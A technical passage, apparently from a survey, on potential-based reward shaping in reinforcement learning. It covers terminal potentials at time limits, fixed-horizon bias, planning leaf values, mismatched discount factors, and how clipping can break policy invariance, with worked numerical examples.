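This could have mattered a good deal in their experiments. In one task, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps per episode. They used the Stable-Baselines3 DQN with default settings, and got the best results after lowering all potentials by 100, to between −100 and −99. With γ = 0.99, if the learner bootstrapped at the cut-off while the program set the potential to zero, it would have received an unearned bonus of 98 to 99 each time. If it did not bootstrap, zeroing was correct, but a large reward on the last step can still mislead an agent early in training, and some of their grid runs got stuck oscillating around a state where an earlier episode had stopped.

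Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the potential at the time limit, arguing that the last state is not terminal. They state that shaping leaves the critic's errors unchanged only if, among other conditions, the program bootstraps correctly at the limit. They trained with Stable-Baselines3's PPO, which bootstraps when the environment reports a truncation. Their bound on the leftover term covers a different case, the sum of rewards up to the limit with no value added for later rewards.

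The rules therefore conflict only if they are meant to apply to every time limit. Zeroing the potential is correct for a learner that treats the cut-off as an end worth zero, and keeping it is correct for one that bootstraps. A researcher who takes the rule from one paper and the learning code from another can easily mismatch the two, especially because libraries, and even versions of the same library, differ in how they handle time limits by default.

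### Shaping rewards that depend on the clock

Zeroing the potential at a fixed time makes the shaping reward for a move depend on when the move happens. A step from B to C earns 1.4 in the middle of an episode and −4 on the last step. The theorem requires the potential to be a fixed function of the state, and it no longer is.

The shaping rewards still cancel, because the potential the agent receives on arriving in a state at a given time is the same one it loses on leaving at that time. If the state includes the remaining time, the potential is again an ordinary function of the state. C with three steps left and C with none left are then different states, and only the second is terminal.

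An agent that cannot observe the clock cannot tell these states apart. Since D is zero on every episode, shaping still preserves the ranking of all policies the agent can follow. But those policies do not include waiting in the safe state until the last step and then jumping. The time limit causes this loss, with or without shaping.

The learned values are also distorted, but zeroing the potential does not make them worse in the long run. Suppose again that a fraction p of the moves from B to C fall on the last step, but that the learner now treats the cut-off as an end worth zero. Without shaping, its target for the move is 9 before the last step and 0 on it, which averages 9(1 − p). With shaping and a zeroed potential, the targets are 5 and −4, which average 9(1 − p) − 4. The averages differ by the potential of B, as they should. An agent that cannot observe the clock therefore learns the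 same mistaken ranking of actions as it would without shaping, provided that p is the same.

Early in training, the shaping does add confusion. While all values are still zero, the unshaped targets for the move are both 0, but the shaped targets are 1.4 and −4. To an agent without a clock, moving to C seems to earn a reward that sometimes turns into a penalty at random.

The fraction p also changes as the agent learns. Pardo and colleagues note that if an agent stays in its starting state for all T steps of an episode, the episode ends on one in T of its steps there, but if the agent always moves away, the episode never ends there. Experience stored earlier in training therefore misrepresents how often episodes end in a state. In a grid task with a limit of 200 steps, they found that when Q-learning treated the limit as the end of the task, it quickly got worse as the store of past experience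 grew. When it bootstrapped at the limit, it learned much faster and the size of the store had almost no effect.

If the time limit is part of the task, adding the remaining time to the agent's observations removes the conflict. Pardo and colleagues did this for PPO agents, scaling the remaining time to lie between −1 and 1, and compared them with ordinary PPO agents on 19 simulated control tasks. The agents that observed the remaining time performed significantly better. In several tasks the ordinary agents kept up at first and then levelled off, because they reached the limit more often as they improved. With γ = 1, the ordinary agents often failed drastically. These experiments did not involve potential-based shaping, but a shaping reward that changes on the last step is another reason to let the agent observe the remaining time.

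Agents without a clock still often do well. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons, including limits so long that the agent rarely reaches them, discounting that gives the end of the episode little weight, and observations that reveal the time indirectly, such as the distance a robot has covered. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agent had neither a clock nor a memory, although its task reward for reaching the goal fell steadily with each step, from about 1 to 0.1.

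If the time limit exists only for training, the agent doesn't need to observe the time. When the update bootstraps from C and keeps C's potential, the step from B to C earns a shaping reward of 1.4 and has a target of 5, whether or not the episode stops there.

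## Fixed horizons: how large the bias is and when it matters

Suppose every episode stops after H steps, the learner counts no reward after the stop, and the final potential is not set to zero. Each episode then has a residual of γ^H Φ(s_H), the discounted potential of its final state. The harm depends on the weight γ^H, how much the final potentials vary, and how much the policies differ in task return.

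| Discount factor | Steps in an episode | Weight of the last potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.61 |
| 0.98 | 70 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 324 | 0.04 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.37 |

The discount weight on the last potential falls to about 0.37 after 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 1,000 steps if γ is 0.999. The weight falls below 0.01 after 459 steps if γ is 0.99, and after about 4,600 if γ is 0.999.

Even a small weight on the final potential can matter, because discounting shrinks late task rewards too. With γ = 0.99, a task reward of 1 on step 300 adds 0.05 to the return, and a potential of 1 at the end of a 324-step episode adds 0.04. If an agent needs most of the episode to earn any task reward, the final potential can affect the return about as much as that reward does, however long the episode is.

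### How long an episode has to be

In *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) derive an episode length long enough to preserve the order of policies. They compare shaped training on H-step episodes with a task that never stops, which they regard as the real problem. Potentials lie between 0 and Φmax, task rewards between 0 and Rmax, and γ is below 1.

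Take two policies, one of which is better in the endless task. Training can get their order wrong for two reasons. The worse policy may end its episodes in a state with potential Φmax while the better one ends in a state with potential 0, which tilts the comparison by γ^H Φmax. The cut-off also hides all rewards after step H. At worst the better policy would have earned Rmax on every hidden step and the other nothing, a difference of γ^H Rmax/(1 − γ). The order is therefore safe if

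γ^H [Φmax + Rmax/(1 − γ)] < difference in value between the two policies.

For a value difference of 0.01, with Φmax = 1, Rmax = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bracket is 1 + 100 = 101. The weight 0.99^H must be below 0.01/101, or about 0.0001, which requires a horizon H of roughly 917 steps.

Shaping contributes very little to this number. Of the 101 in the bracket, 100 comes from the hidden task rewards, and without any shaping the condition would still require about 916 steps. If the time limit is part of the task, there are no hidden rewards, so the condition becomes γ^H Φmax < 0.01, where 0.01 is now the difference in return over H steps. In that case, 459 steps are enough.

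To preserve the order of all policies, the condition has to hold for the pair with the smallest nonzero difference in value, which Canonaco and colleagues call very restrictive. If policies may choose actions at random, no finite horizon satisfies it, because slightly different probabilities can produce policies with arbitrarily close values. If only deterministic policies count, and the task has finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest nonzero difference, so a long enough finite horizon satisfies the condition.

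Their corollary applies only to the optimal policy, so only the difference in value between the best and second-best policies matters. This condition is easier to satisfy, but the difference can still be tiny. Suppose the second-best policy makes one mistake that lowers the return by 0.1, in a situation that arises once in 10,000 episodes. The difference in value is then 0.00001, and the required length rises from 917 steps to about 1,605. The required length depends on the logarithm of the difference, so each tenfold reduction in the difference adds only about 229 steps.

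Missing this target does little harm if the resulting policy is only 0.00001 worse. The same reasoning bounds the loss when the horizon is too short for the corollary. A policy that is optimal in shaped training loses at most γ^H [Φmax + Rmax/(1 − γ)] in the infinite-horizon task. With 500 steps and the numbers above, this bound is 0.66, in a task where values can reach 100.

### Tasks with a single goal

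Many tasks give no reward until the agent reaches a goal. For these tasks, Canonaco and colleagues state a theorem that, if the potential is bounded, shaping preserves the order of all policies that reach the goal within H steps, whatever the size of γ^H. They conclude that designers of such tasks can use ordinary shaping without worrying about the potential at the final step.

A short calculation shows when this is true. Let the goal g pay 1 and end the episode, and suppose the agent enters it on step h. The task return is γ^(h−1) and the residual is γ^h Φ(g), so apart from the starting potential the shaped return is

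γ^(h−1) [1 + γΦ(g)].

Shaping multiplies the task return by the same factor for every arrival time. If arrival times are random, it multiplies the average return by that factor too, as long as the agent reaches the goal in every episode. The ranking of policies is then unchanged if the factor is positive, which requires Φ(g) > −1/γ.

The theorem requires only a bounded potential, but its proof also assumes that the potential is highest at the goal. Even with that assumption the theorem fails, because a strongly negative goal potential favours delay, as in the earlier example of a goal worth 5 with a potential of −10. If the goal has a reward of 1 and a potential of −5, every other state has a potential of −6, and γ is 0.99, the factor is −3.95. Ignoring the starting potential, the shaped return is −3.61 for an agent that reaches the goal in 10 steps and −3.26 for one that takes 20, so the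 slower agent has the higher return. The error in the proof is the assumption that a policy with a higher task return also has a higher discounted goal potential, which is false when that potential is negative.

The bias can matter even if all potentials are positive, when policies sometimes miss the goal. Suppose episodes last at most 50 steps, γ is 0.99 and the goal has a potential of 1. A northern route reaches the goal on step 40 in 60% of episodes and otherwise leaves the agent in a dead end with a potential of 0. A southern route reaches the goal on step 40 in 50% of episodes and otherwise leaves the agent next to the goal when time runs out, in a state with a potential of 0.95.

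| Route | Average task return | Average residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| South | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The northern route is better for the task, but the shaped reward favours the southern one because its failures end in states with high potential. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that every episode of the policies being compared ends at the goal's potential. In a task with random transitions, even a good policy may violate that assumption.

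### What setting the last potential to zero costs

Setting the last potential to zero would remove both errors, but *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) points out a drawback in tasks of this kind. If the goal is the only source of reward and the last potential is always zero, every episode that misses the goal has the same shaped return, −Φ(s₀). An agent that never left the first room gets the same return as one that stopped a step short of the goal. If the last potential is kept, the agent that stopped near the goal gets more.

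The zero rule still leaves guidance within the episode, because each step towards the goal earns a shaping reward. But Wiewiora proved that, for a tabular learner, this guidance works like a set of starting values. The learner gradually overwrites them, and after enough failures it learns, correctly, that unfinished episodes earn nothing. A nonzero last potential is a real change to the rewards, so its influence lasts throughout training. Cipollone and colleagues want this lasting influence on exploration and accept that it may change the optimal policy.

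One way to recover the right policy is to train two learners on the same experience. The first receives the task reward plus the shaping reward and chooses the actions, with some random exploration. The second receives only the task reward and never acts during training. Its policy is the final result. Both must use an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning, which can learn about the best policy from actions that a different policy chose. The second learner converges to an optimal policy of the original task if every action keeps a positive probability in every state. The scheme needs no extra steps in the environment, but it doubles the number of learning updates.

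Convergence may take a very long time if the shaped reward favors the worse goal. Suppose the better of two goals lies ten moves away from the first learner's preferred route, and the agent picks one of four moves at random a tenth of the time. Each of the ten moves has probability 0.025, so the chance of making all of them in a row is about 10⁻¹⁶, and the second learner would hardly ever reach the better goal.

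Cipollone and colleagues tested their scheme on a grid of eight rooms. The agent started in the upper-left room and had 70 steps to reach the goal. Each move had a 4% chance of failing, and the agent then moved at random. To get the potential, they first solved a simplified task in which each room was one state, then used each room's optimal value as the potential for all its cells. Ordinary Q-learning did not converge in reasonable time, while the scheme steadily reached optimal behaviour. When they set the last potential to zero, the scheme learned noticeably less well.

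They offer a bound on how much task return the shaped learner's best policy can lose, but it is too loose to explain this success. The bound is

2n(ε + γν)/(1 − γ)²,

where n is the number of abstract states and ν measures how much the true values vary among the places where the agent can enter a room from a given neighbour. The number ε is the largest difference between the shaped and the true optimal policy in the probability of leaving a room for a particular neighbour after a particular number of steps. In the eight-room grid, ν is zero because single doorways connect the rooms. With n = 8 and γ = 0.98, the bound is 40,000ε. Since no policy in this task is worth more than 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.000025.

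In the same eight-room task, Canonaco and colleagues compared the two-learner scheme with a single Q-learner that trained on the shaped reward and kept the last potential. The single learner did better on average over ten runs. They attribute this to their theorem that tasks of this kind have no bias to correct.

Their proof assumes that the goal has the highest potential, which need not hold for potentials of this type. Under Cipollone and colleagues' definition, no reward follows the goal, so its value, and therefore its potential, is zero, while the neighbouring room has a potential close to 1. Shaping still gives the agent no reason to wait outside the goal, because running out of time next to it adds at most 0.98⁷⁰ ≈ 0.243 to the return, and entering it on the last possible step adds 0.98⁶⁹ ≈ 0.248.

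The single learner had another advantage, unrelated to bias. Its updates included the shaping rewards, so it could learn which rooms were promising before it reached the goal. The second learner in the two-learner scheme gets no reward until the agent reaches the goal, and then has to pass that value back one state at a time. The comparison therefore shows that the simpler method works when the last potential does little harm. A task with two goals and misleading potentials would be a harder test. Canonaco and colleagues accept that the two-learner scheme is still a sound choice outside single-goal tasks.

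Even Cipollone and colleagues did not always report the learner with the guarantee. In an experiment where a simulated robot had to visit two rooms and interact with anyone inside, they plotted the performance of the learner trained on the shaped reward. Episodes lasted up to 200 steps with γ = 0.99, so the last potential had a weight of at most 0.13 when time ran out. The shaped learner still did much better than an unshaped one.

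### Potentials at the edge of a search

In planning, designers have a reason to leave a nonzero potential at the end. A planner uses a model of the task to search a limited number of steps ahead before each move, and by default it leaves out everything beyond the last step. Designers therefore often add a leaf value, which is an estimate of the future return, to each state at the edge of the search. Chess programs do the same when they score the positions where their search stops.

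Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, prove that leaf values and potentials are interchangeable. Shaping adds γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀) to the return of each H-step path, as it does for an episode. Using Φ as the leaf value adds only the first term, but the second is the same for all paths, so both methods rank the paths identically. The γ^H Φ(s_H) term, which can mislead a learner, therefore provides the leaf value that a planner needs.

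In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, state B has an exit worth 8, and moving on to C is worth 9 because the goal one step beyond pays 10. A planner that looks only one step ahead sees the following:

| Potentials | Exit | Move to C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | Exit |
| 4 for B, 6 for C, but C set to 0 at the edge | 4 | −4 | Exit |
| 4 for B, 6 for C | 4 | 1.4 | Exit |
| 9 for B, 10 for C (the optimal values) | −1 | 0 | Move to C |

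Setting the potential to zero at the edge of the search leaves the gap between the two options at 8, so the planner makes the same mistake as it would without shaping. A potential of 6 for C narrows the gap without closing it. The planner chooses correctly only if C's potential is above 8/0.9, or about 8.9.

If the leaf values equal V*, the planner chooses correctly at any search depth, provided that it considers every action and every possible next state. If the leaf values are wrong by at most e, its action values are wrong by at most γ^H e. It can then prefer the worse of two actions only if their true values differ by at most 2γ^H e, a bound that depends on the error in the potential and not on its size.

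The same holds when the time limit is used only for training. Canonaco and colleagues' general condition adds the hidden rewards and the last potential together, as if both always favoured the wrong policy. But a potential close to V* roughly replaces the hidden rewards. If it equals V*, the best policy for the endless task is still optimal in shaped training on episodes of any length. Leaving the last potential in place has the same effect as bootstrapping at the cut-off with the designer's value estimate instead of the learner's. A poor potential therefore does the same harm as a poor bootstrap estimate, but more training does not correct the potential.

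Leaf values cannot correct every planning error. Many planners sample only some of the possible paths, which adds errors throughout the search. Sorg and colleagues note that a potential gives the same adjustment to any two paths with the same start, end and length, even if the planner's estimate is wrong for only one of them. They therefore also optimise rewards of any form, which can treat the two paths differently but lack the guarantee of the 1999 theorem.

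In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, Eck, Soh and colleagues applied potentials to planners that observe only part of the state and assign probabilities to the rest. In the test problem, an agent crosses a grid of rocks whose quality it does not know. It receives 10 for sampling a good rock, −10 for a bad one and 10 for leaving the grid. A planner that searches only a few steps ahead tends to leave as soon as it can, because the exit reward is certain and the benefits of checking more rocks lie beyond its search. One potential favoured becoming more certain about the rocks before leaving, and the agent earned much more task reward with it than without shaping. All three potentials they tried improved the result at the shortest search depths.

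In a 2016 paper, the same researchers examined how this affects policy invariance. According to Grześ, they proved that shaping with a nonzero last potential preserves the optimal policy only in the limit, as the horizon goes to infinity and the weight γ^H goes to zero. Forbes and colleagues credit the 2016 paper with first noting the problem in episodic tasks, but Grześ's 2010 doctoral thesis already contained an example.

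Grześ calls the limit theorem complementary to the zero rule. The zero rule gives exact invariance at any horizon, while the limit theorem covers planning, where the last potential must not be zero. Yet the paper's conclusion extends the zero rule to UCT, a widely used planning algorithm that samples paths of limited length. Setting the potential to zero at the end of each path preserves the best plan for the truncated search. But UCT uses that search to approximate a longer task, and the zeros remove any information the potential could provide about rewards beyond the cutoff.

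## Shaping with a different discount factor from the learner's

*Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) states that the γ in the shaping reward must be the same as the γ in the agent's update rule. Many programs don't match the two, often because they leave γ out of the shaping reward and reward the agent for the plain change in potential. The error then recurs at every step, so setting the terminal potential to zero does not fix it.

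### What a mismatch adds to each step

Suppose the shaping reward uses a factor γ_s while the learner discounts with γ. Adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) gives

γ_s Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ_s − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracket is the correct shaping reward. The remainder pays or charges the agent for the state it arrives in, whether or not it made any progress. Over an episode of N steps the brackets cancel as usual, which leaves the residual

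D = γ^N Φ(s_N) + (γ_s − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γ^(N−1) Φ(s_N)].

A zero terminal potential removes the terms with s_N, but the potentials of all the other states remain.

If an agent stays forever in a state with potential Φ, the mismatch adds (γ_s − γ)Φ/(1 − γ) to its return. The effect therefore depends on the size of the mismatch relative to 1 − γ. If the learner uses 0.999 and the shaping uses 0.998, the factors differ by only 0.001, but the mismatch lowers the return from staying by the full potential Φ.

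The direction of the bias depends on two signs:

| | Positive potentials | Negative potentials |
|---|---|---|
| γ_s above γ | Pays for every step, most in promising states. The agent lingers near the goal. | Charges for every step, most in unpromising states. The agent hurries to any ending. |
| γ_s below γ | Charges for every step, most in promising states. The agent avoids them or ends early. | Pays for every step, most in unpromising states. The agent stays away from the goal. |

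### The agent that waits beside the goal

The commonest mismatch is the plain progress reward Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ_s is 1, combined with a learner that uses γ = 0.99. Let the agent stand beside a goal worth 1, in a state with a potential of 10, and let the goal have a potential of zero. Its options are:

| | Enter the goal | Wait one step | Wait forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping with 1 | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 |
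| Shaping with 0.99 | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 | 9.9 − 10 = −0.1 | −0.1/0.01 = −10 |

With the plain progress reward, the agent waits forever. Entering later only postpones the −9. With the correct discount factor, waiting forever returns −10 in total, so entering is better by 1.

A much smaller mismatch is enough to cause this. The agent waits outside the goal whenever 10(γ_s − 0.99)/0.01 exceeds the task reward of 1, which happens for any shaping factor above 0.991.

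Loops can also become rewarding again. If the agent moves from a state with a potential of 0 to one with a potential of 10 and back, the plain progress reward is 10 and then −10. The learner discounts the penalty to −9.9 because it comes one step later, so the round trip adds 0.1 to the return. With the correct factor, it adds 0.

A program that breaks the zero-terminal rule can hide the mismatch. If the goal keeps a potential of 11, entering it from a state with potential 10 gives a reward of 1 + 11 − 10 = 2, so the agent enters. Subtracting 11 from every potential doesn't change the differences between them, so potentials of −1 beside the goal and 0 at the goal have the same effect. A designer who uses minus the distance to the goal as the potential may therefore never notice the mismatch.

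The agent now finishes, but it may take the wrong route. Ignoring the starting potential, entering the goal on step N adds 12 × 0.99^(N−1) to the shaped return, and each earlier state adds 1% of its potential, discounted. Suppose a short route reaches the goal in 10 steps through states with a potential of 2, and a long route takes 20 steps through states with a potential of 10. The short route is better because its task return is 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the long route. But the agent takes the long route because its shaped return is 11.7, compared with 11.1 for the short one.

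Using minus the distance to the goal as the potential can also make a fatal ending attractive. Suppose the agent is 50 steps from the goal and next to a pit, and both endings have a potential of zero. Falling in gives an immediate reward of 0 − (−50) = 50. Walking to the goal earns 1 for each of the 50 steps and another 1 for the goal, for a discounted return of 40.1, so the agent jumps into the pit. If the shaping uses the learner's discount factor, the pit still gives 50, but the walk is worth 50.6.

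### Why each shaping reward belongs to one discount factor

Jenner and colleagues provide the tools to show that no different potential can turn mismatched rewards back into correct ones. They treat shaping as a gradient, by analogy with physics, where the work gravity does on a hiker depends on the starting and final heights but not on the path. On a graph of states and possible moves, the usual gradient of Φ is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Their gradient is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and γ is part of the graph's definition.

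They call a reward function conservative if all infinite paths that start in the same state have the same discounted sum of rewards. For γ below 1, they prove that the conservative reward functions are exactly the gradients of bounded potentials.

The plain progress reward fails this test. An agent that stays in s forever collects 0, while one that moves to s′ and stays there collects Φ(s′) − Φ(s). For a general γ_s the two sums differ by

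(γ_s − γ)/(1 − γ) × [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)].

If the agent can stay put in every state, this difference is zero for all moves only when every move connects two states of equal potential, and such a potential offers no guidance. The shaping reward computed from a useful potential with the wrong discount factor is therefore not the correct shaping reward for any other potential.

Jenner and colleagues also prove that a shaping reward must be conservative to preserve the optimal policies of every task on the graph. They assume only that, wherever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them, whereas the original 1999 proof assumed that nothing was known about which moves are possible. Knowing that an agent in a grid cannot jump between distant cells therefore does not make a mismatch safe. A particular task may still keep its optimal policies if its suboptimal policies fall short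 of optimal by more than the spread of D.

Their notion of curl gives programmers a quick check, which compares two-step routes with the same start and end, one through state b and the other through state c. The discounted sums of the shaping rewards along the two routes are equal if the discount factors match, and otherwise differ by (γ_s − γ)[Φ(b) − Φ(c)]. For the plain progress reward (γ_s = 1), the difference is 0.08 when Φ(b) = 10, Φ(c) = 2 and γ = 0.99.

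### Why designers leave the discount out

Some designers deliberately drop the discount factor from the shaping reward, because correct shaping can give small steps of progress a negative reward. With γ = 0.99, a move from a potential of 10 to 10.05 earns 9.95 − 10 = −0.05. The reward is positive only if the potential rises by more than about 1% in one step. Müller and Kudenko describe this as a limitation of shaping with continuous potentials, whose values change little between consecutive states. Grześ (2010) had already devoted a chapter of *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis* to how the discount factor and the sign of the potential affect the rewards the agent receives.

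Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) give the clearest documented case of this mismatch in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to run, using potentials for upright posture, body height and leg position. Their PPO learner used γ = 0.99, but they set the factor in the shaping reward to 1. They acknowledge that this "technically" sacrifices policy invariance, but report that it made training much faster and more stable. The robot chose an action every hundredth of a second, so with a shaping factor of 0.99, a potential would have had to rise by about 1% in that time to earn a positive reward.

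Their reward table suggests why the mismatch did little harm. The mismatch added 1% of the robot's potential to its reward on every step. The potentials could add up to 6 at most, so this bonus was at most 0.06 per step, while the reward for following the commanded speed and turning rate went up to 15. The bias also encouraged the robot to stay upright, since positive potentials with γ_s = 1 reward the agent for prolonging the episode, and the robot's episodes ended early when it tipped over.

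The same team also trained robots with the posture, height and leg terms as ordinary rewards, given in full on every step. The mismatch has the same effect as adding those rewards at 1% of their weight or less. Robots trained with the ordinary rewards ran closer to the target body height of 0.60 metres, averaging 0.596 metres compared with 0.639 metres for robots trained with the potentials. In a task with one small reward at the end, an added reward of 1% of the potential per step could easily outweigh the goal reward, as in the waiting example.

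### How mismatches get into programs

Shaping code is often in the environment or a wrapper around it, while the discount factor is set in the learner, so the two share a value of γ only if the programmer passes it to both. For example, OmniGibson's environment rewards the plain change in potential, which is correct only for a learner with γ = 1.

Reward functions written by language models may also lack access to the learner's discount factor. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a model write Python functions that add shaping rewards, then trained PPO agents on them with γ = 0.99. Each function received the observation, the action, the reward, the termination and truncation signals, and some further information about the state, but not γ. Wang and colleagues note that the resulting rewards do not enforce the discount correction, so policy invariance is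 not guaranteed. The functions could also include other terms, such as penalties for stagnation, so the discount alone does not explain their failures.

The two discount factors can also start out equal and then differ after tuning. Tessler and Mannor (2020) observe in *Reward Tweaking* that researchers now treat γ as a setting to adjust, although changing it changes the underlying task. Suppose a designer writes 0.99 into the shaping code and later raises the learner's γ to 0.999 so that the agent values a goal 500 steps away. The goal gives a reward of 1, and the states on the way have a potential of 0.5. At 0.999, the path to the goal has a task return of 0.61, but the mismatch subtracts 0.0045 per step, which adds up to 1.77 after discounting. If a hazard beside the start ends the episode with no reward, the agent prefers the hazard. Changing both factors together prevents this, and shaping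 then preserves the best policy for the new γ.

#### Repeated and longer actions

Many environments repeat each chosen action for k frames, add up the rewards and return the sum to the learner, which discounts once per choice. If the shaping code runs inside the repetition and uses the learner's γ on every frame, the sum over x₀, …, x_k is

γΦ(x_k) − Φ(x₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(x₁) + … + Φ(x_(k−1))].

The first two terms are the correct shaping reward for one choice, and the rest is a penalty for the frames in between. With four frames per choice, γ = 0.99 and potentials of about 10, the penalty is about 0.3 per choice, or a discounted total of about 30 over an infinite horizon. Computing the shaping reward once per choice, outside the action repeat, removes the penalty.

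Other learners do discount the frames within an action, so an action of k steps multiplies later rewards by γ^k. The correct shaping reward is then γ^k Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the sum of the discounted shaping rewards for the k single steps. Using γ instead adds an extra (γ − γ^k)Φ(s′), which favours slow actions when potentials are positive. For example, with γ = 0.99, if two actions lead to the same state, with a potential of 10, in 2 steps and in 10 steps, the extra reward is 0.10 for the first and 0.86 for the second. If the task value of that state is 1, the longer delay reduces the discounted task value by only 0.08, so the agent chooses the slow action.

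Changing the control frequency raises a related problem. Jeon and colleagues note that potential-based rewards scale with the length of a time step, since the state changes less in a shorter step. But the mismatch term (γ_s − γ)Φ(s′) does not shrink with the step. If a designer halves the time step and keeps both discount factors the same, the agent makes about half as much progress per step but receives the same mismatch reward twice as often.

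#### Discounts that depend on the state

Some learners use a different discount for different moves. The weight of a later reward is then the product of all the discounts before it, and the potentials cancel if each shaping reward uses the discount of its own move:

F = γ(s, a, s′)Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a learner uses a discount factor of 0.9 for moves into a dangerous region and 0.99 elsewhere, while the shaping uses 0.99 everywhere. Each move into the region then receives 0.09Φ(s′) more shaping reward than it would if the discount factors matched.

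The same formula covers the ends of episodes. Termination is a transition with a discount of zero, which removes the next state's potential and so gives the zero-terminal rule. At a time limit where the learner bootstraps, the discount stays at γ, so the next state's potential is kept. A program can therefore avoid several errors by computing one discount for each transition and applying it to both the value and the potential of the next state.

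### Undiscounted scores and average reward

Researchers often train an agent with γ = 0.99 but judge it by its undiscounted score. Shaping should still use 0.99. Suppose an agent can receive a reward of 1 on step 10 or 3 on step 200. The second option has the higher score, but its discounted return is 0.41, against 0.91 for the first, so the agent learns to take the first with or without shaping. Setting γ_s to 1 would not make the learner maximise the score and would only add the reward terms caused by the mismatch between γ_s and γ.

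Shaped rewards are also a poor measure of an agent's score. With a terminal potential of zero, the undiscounted sum of correct shaping rewards is

−Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + … + Φ(s_(N−1))].

With γ = 0.99, an agent that spends 1,000 steps at a potential of 10 loses about 100 points on this measure. Jeon and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing their agents on unshaped rewards.

Policy-gradient methods often mix the two conventions. Zhang and Laroche point out that practitioners usually train the critic with discounting but omit the factor γ^t that theory puts on the policy update at step t. The discount factor used in shaping has to match the critic's. An advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in a state, is a Q-value minus a value. Correct shaping lowers both by Φ(s), so the advantage stays the same however the policy update weights it.

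If the learner uses γ = 1, the plain progress reward has the right factor. But the guarantee for γ = 1 also requires every episode to end. If the agent in the waiting example can wait forever, the shaped reward still favors waiting over entering. With a step limit and zero potential at the end, an agent that waits eventually loses 10, and entering is again better by 1.

For tasks that never end, a learner can maximise the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020) argue in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* that this often suits such tasks better, because discounting can lead an agent to give up long-term benefits for short-term gains. The correct shaping reward in this setting is the undiscounted difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Over n steps these rewards add up to Φ(s_n) − Φ(s₀), so if Φ is bounded, their average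 per step goes to zero as n grows. Dai (2022) uses this argument in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* to prove that shaping leaves the average reward of every policy unchanged.

When the learner maximizes average reward, the shaping reward should not be discounted. A discount factor of 0.99 would lower the average reward per step by 1% of the agent's average potential. Suppose one routine earns 1 per step at an average potential of 20, and another earns 0.9 at an average potential of 5. With shaping, their averages become 0.8 and 0.85, so the worse routine looks better.

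Jiang and colleagues also allow potentials that depend on the action. The agent then has to add the potential back to its learned values before choosing an action, because the amount that shaping subtracts differs between actions. One of their tests used a simulated cleaning robot that was advised to keep a human in view, because trash tends to appear near people. Following this advice strictly would let trash pile up elsewhere. Shaped agents still learned the optimal policy, and did so faster than unshaped ones. Agents that were forbidden to violate the advice did not learn the optimal policy.

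Dai shows that in a large class of tasks in this setting, shaping can change one measure of difficulty by at most a factor of two. The measure is the expected reward an agent forgoes, compared with earning the maximum on every step, when it travels between the two states for which this loss is largest. It appears in a bound on the total reward that UCRL2, an algorithm for average-reward tasks, loses while learning. Dai adds that shaping might help more with other algorithms or with discounted rewards.

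## Clipping, normalising and filtering shaped rewards

Many training programs alter rewards before the learner receives them, which can stop the shaping rewards from cancelling even when the discount factors match and the terminal potential is zero. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policies are optimal, because it multiplies every return by that number. But if the program alters the bonus for arriving in a state differently from the later penalty for leaving it, part of the potential remains in the return.

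### Clipping

Programs often clip rewards to a fixed range so that a single large reward cannot dominate an update. In a loop of three states with potentials of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, the shaping rewards for one lap without discounting are +0.6, +0.6 and −1.2, which sum to zero. Clipping to between −1 and 1 changes the last reward to −1, so the agent gains 0.2 per lap. With γ = 0.99, circling forever gives a discounted return of about 6.6, so it is better for the agent than reaching a goal with a reward of 1.

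Going around the loop in the opposite direction earns +1.2, −0.6 and −0.6, which clipping turns into a loss of 0.2 per lap. Clipping therefore favours routes that gain potential gradually and lose it suddenly. Sudden losses are common when potentials are positive, because under the zero-terminal rule the last step subtracts the whole potential of the state before it.

Clipping the sum of the task reward and the shaping reward can also hide differences between goals. From a state with a potential of 6, entering a goal with a task reward of 10 gives a sum of 4, and entering one with a task reward of 8 gives a sum of 2, but clipping reduces both sums to 1.

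If designers scale the potential to lie between 0 and 1, every shaping reward lies between −1 and 1, so clipping it at those limits has no effect. But clipping the sum of the task and shaping rewards could still cut off part of the shaping reward. The program should clip only the task reward and add the shaping reward afterwards, even though the sum can then reach 2 or −2.

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop of this kind in a method for training language-model agents. The potential depends on which task conditions the agent has met, and some conditions depend on others. The method clips each change in potential to between -0.3 and 0.3 to keep the step rewards comparable in scale to the final reward. An agent that breaks the first condition in a chain of three and then repairs the damage gains 0.3, even though the task is back in its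 starting state. This happens because the loss comes in one step and the clip removes most of it, while the recovery is spread over smaller steps.

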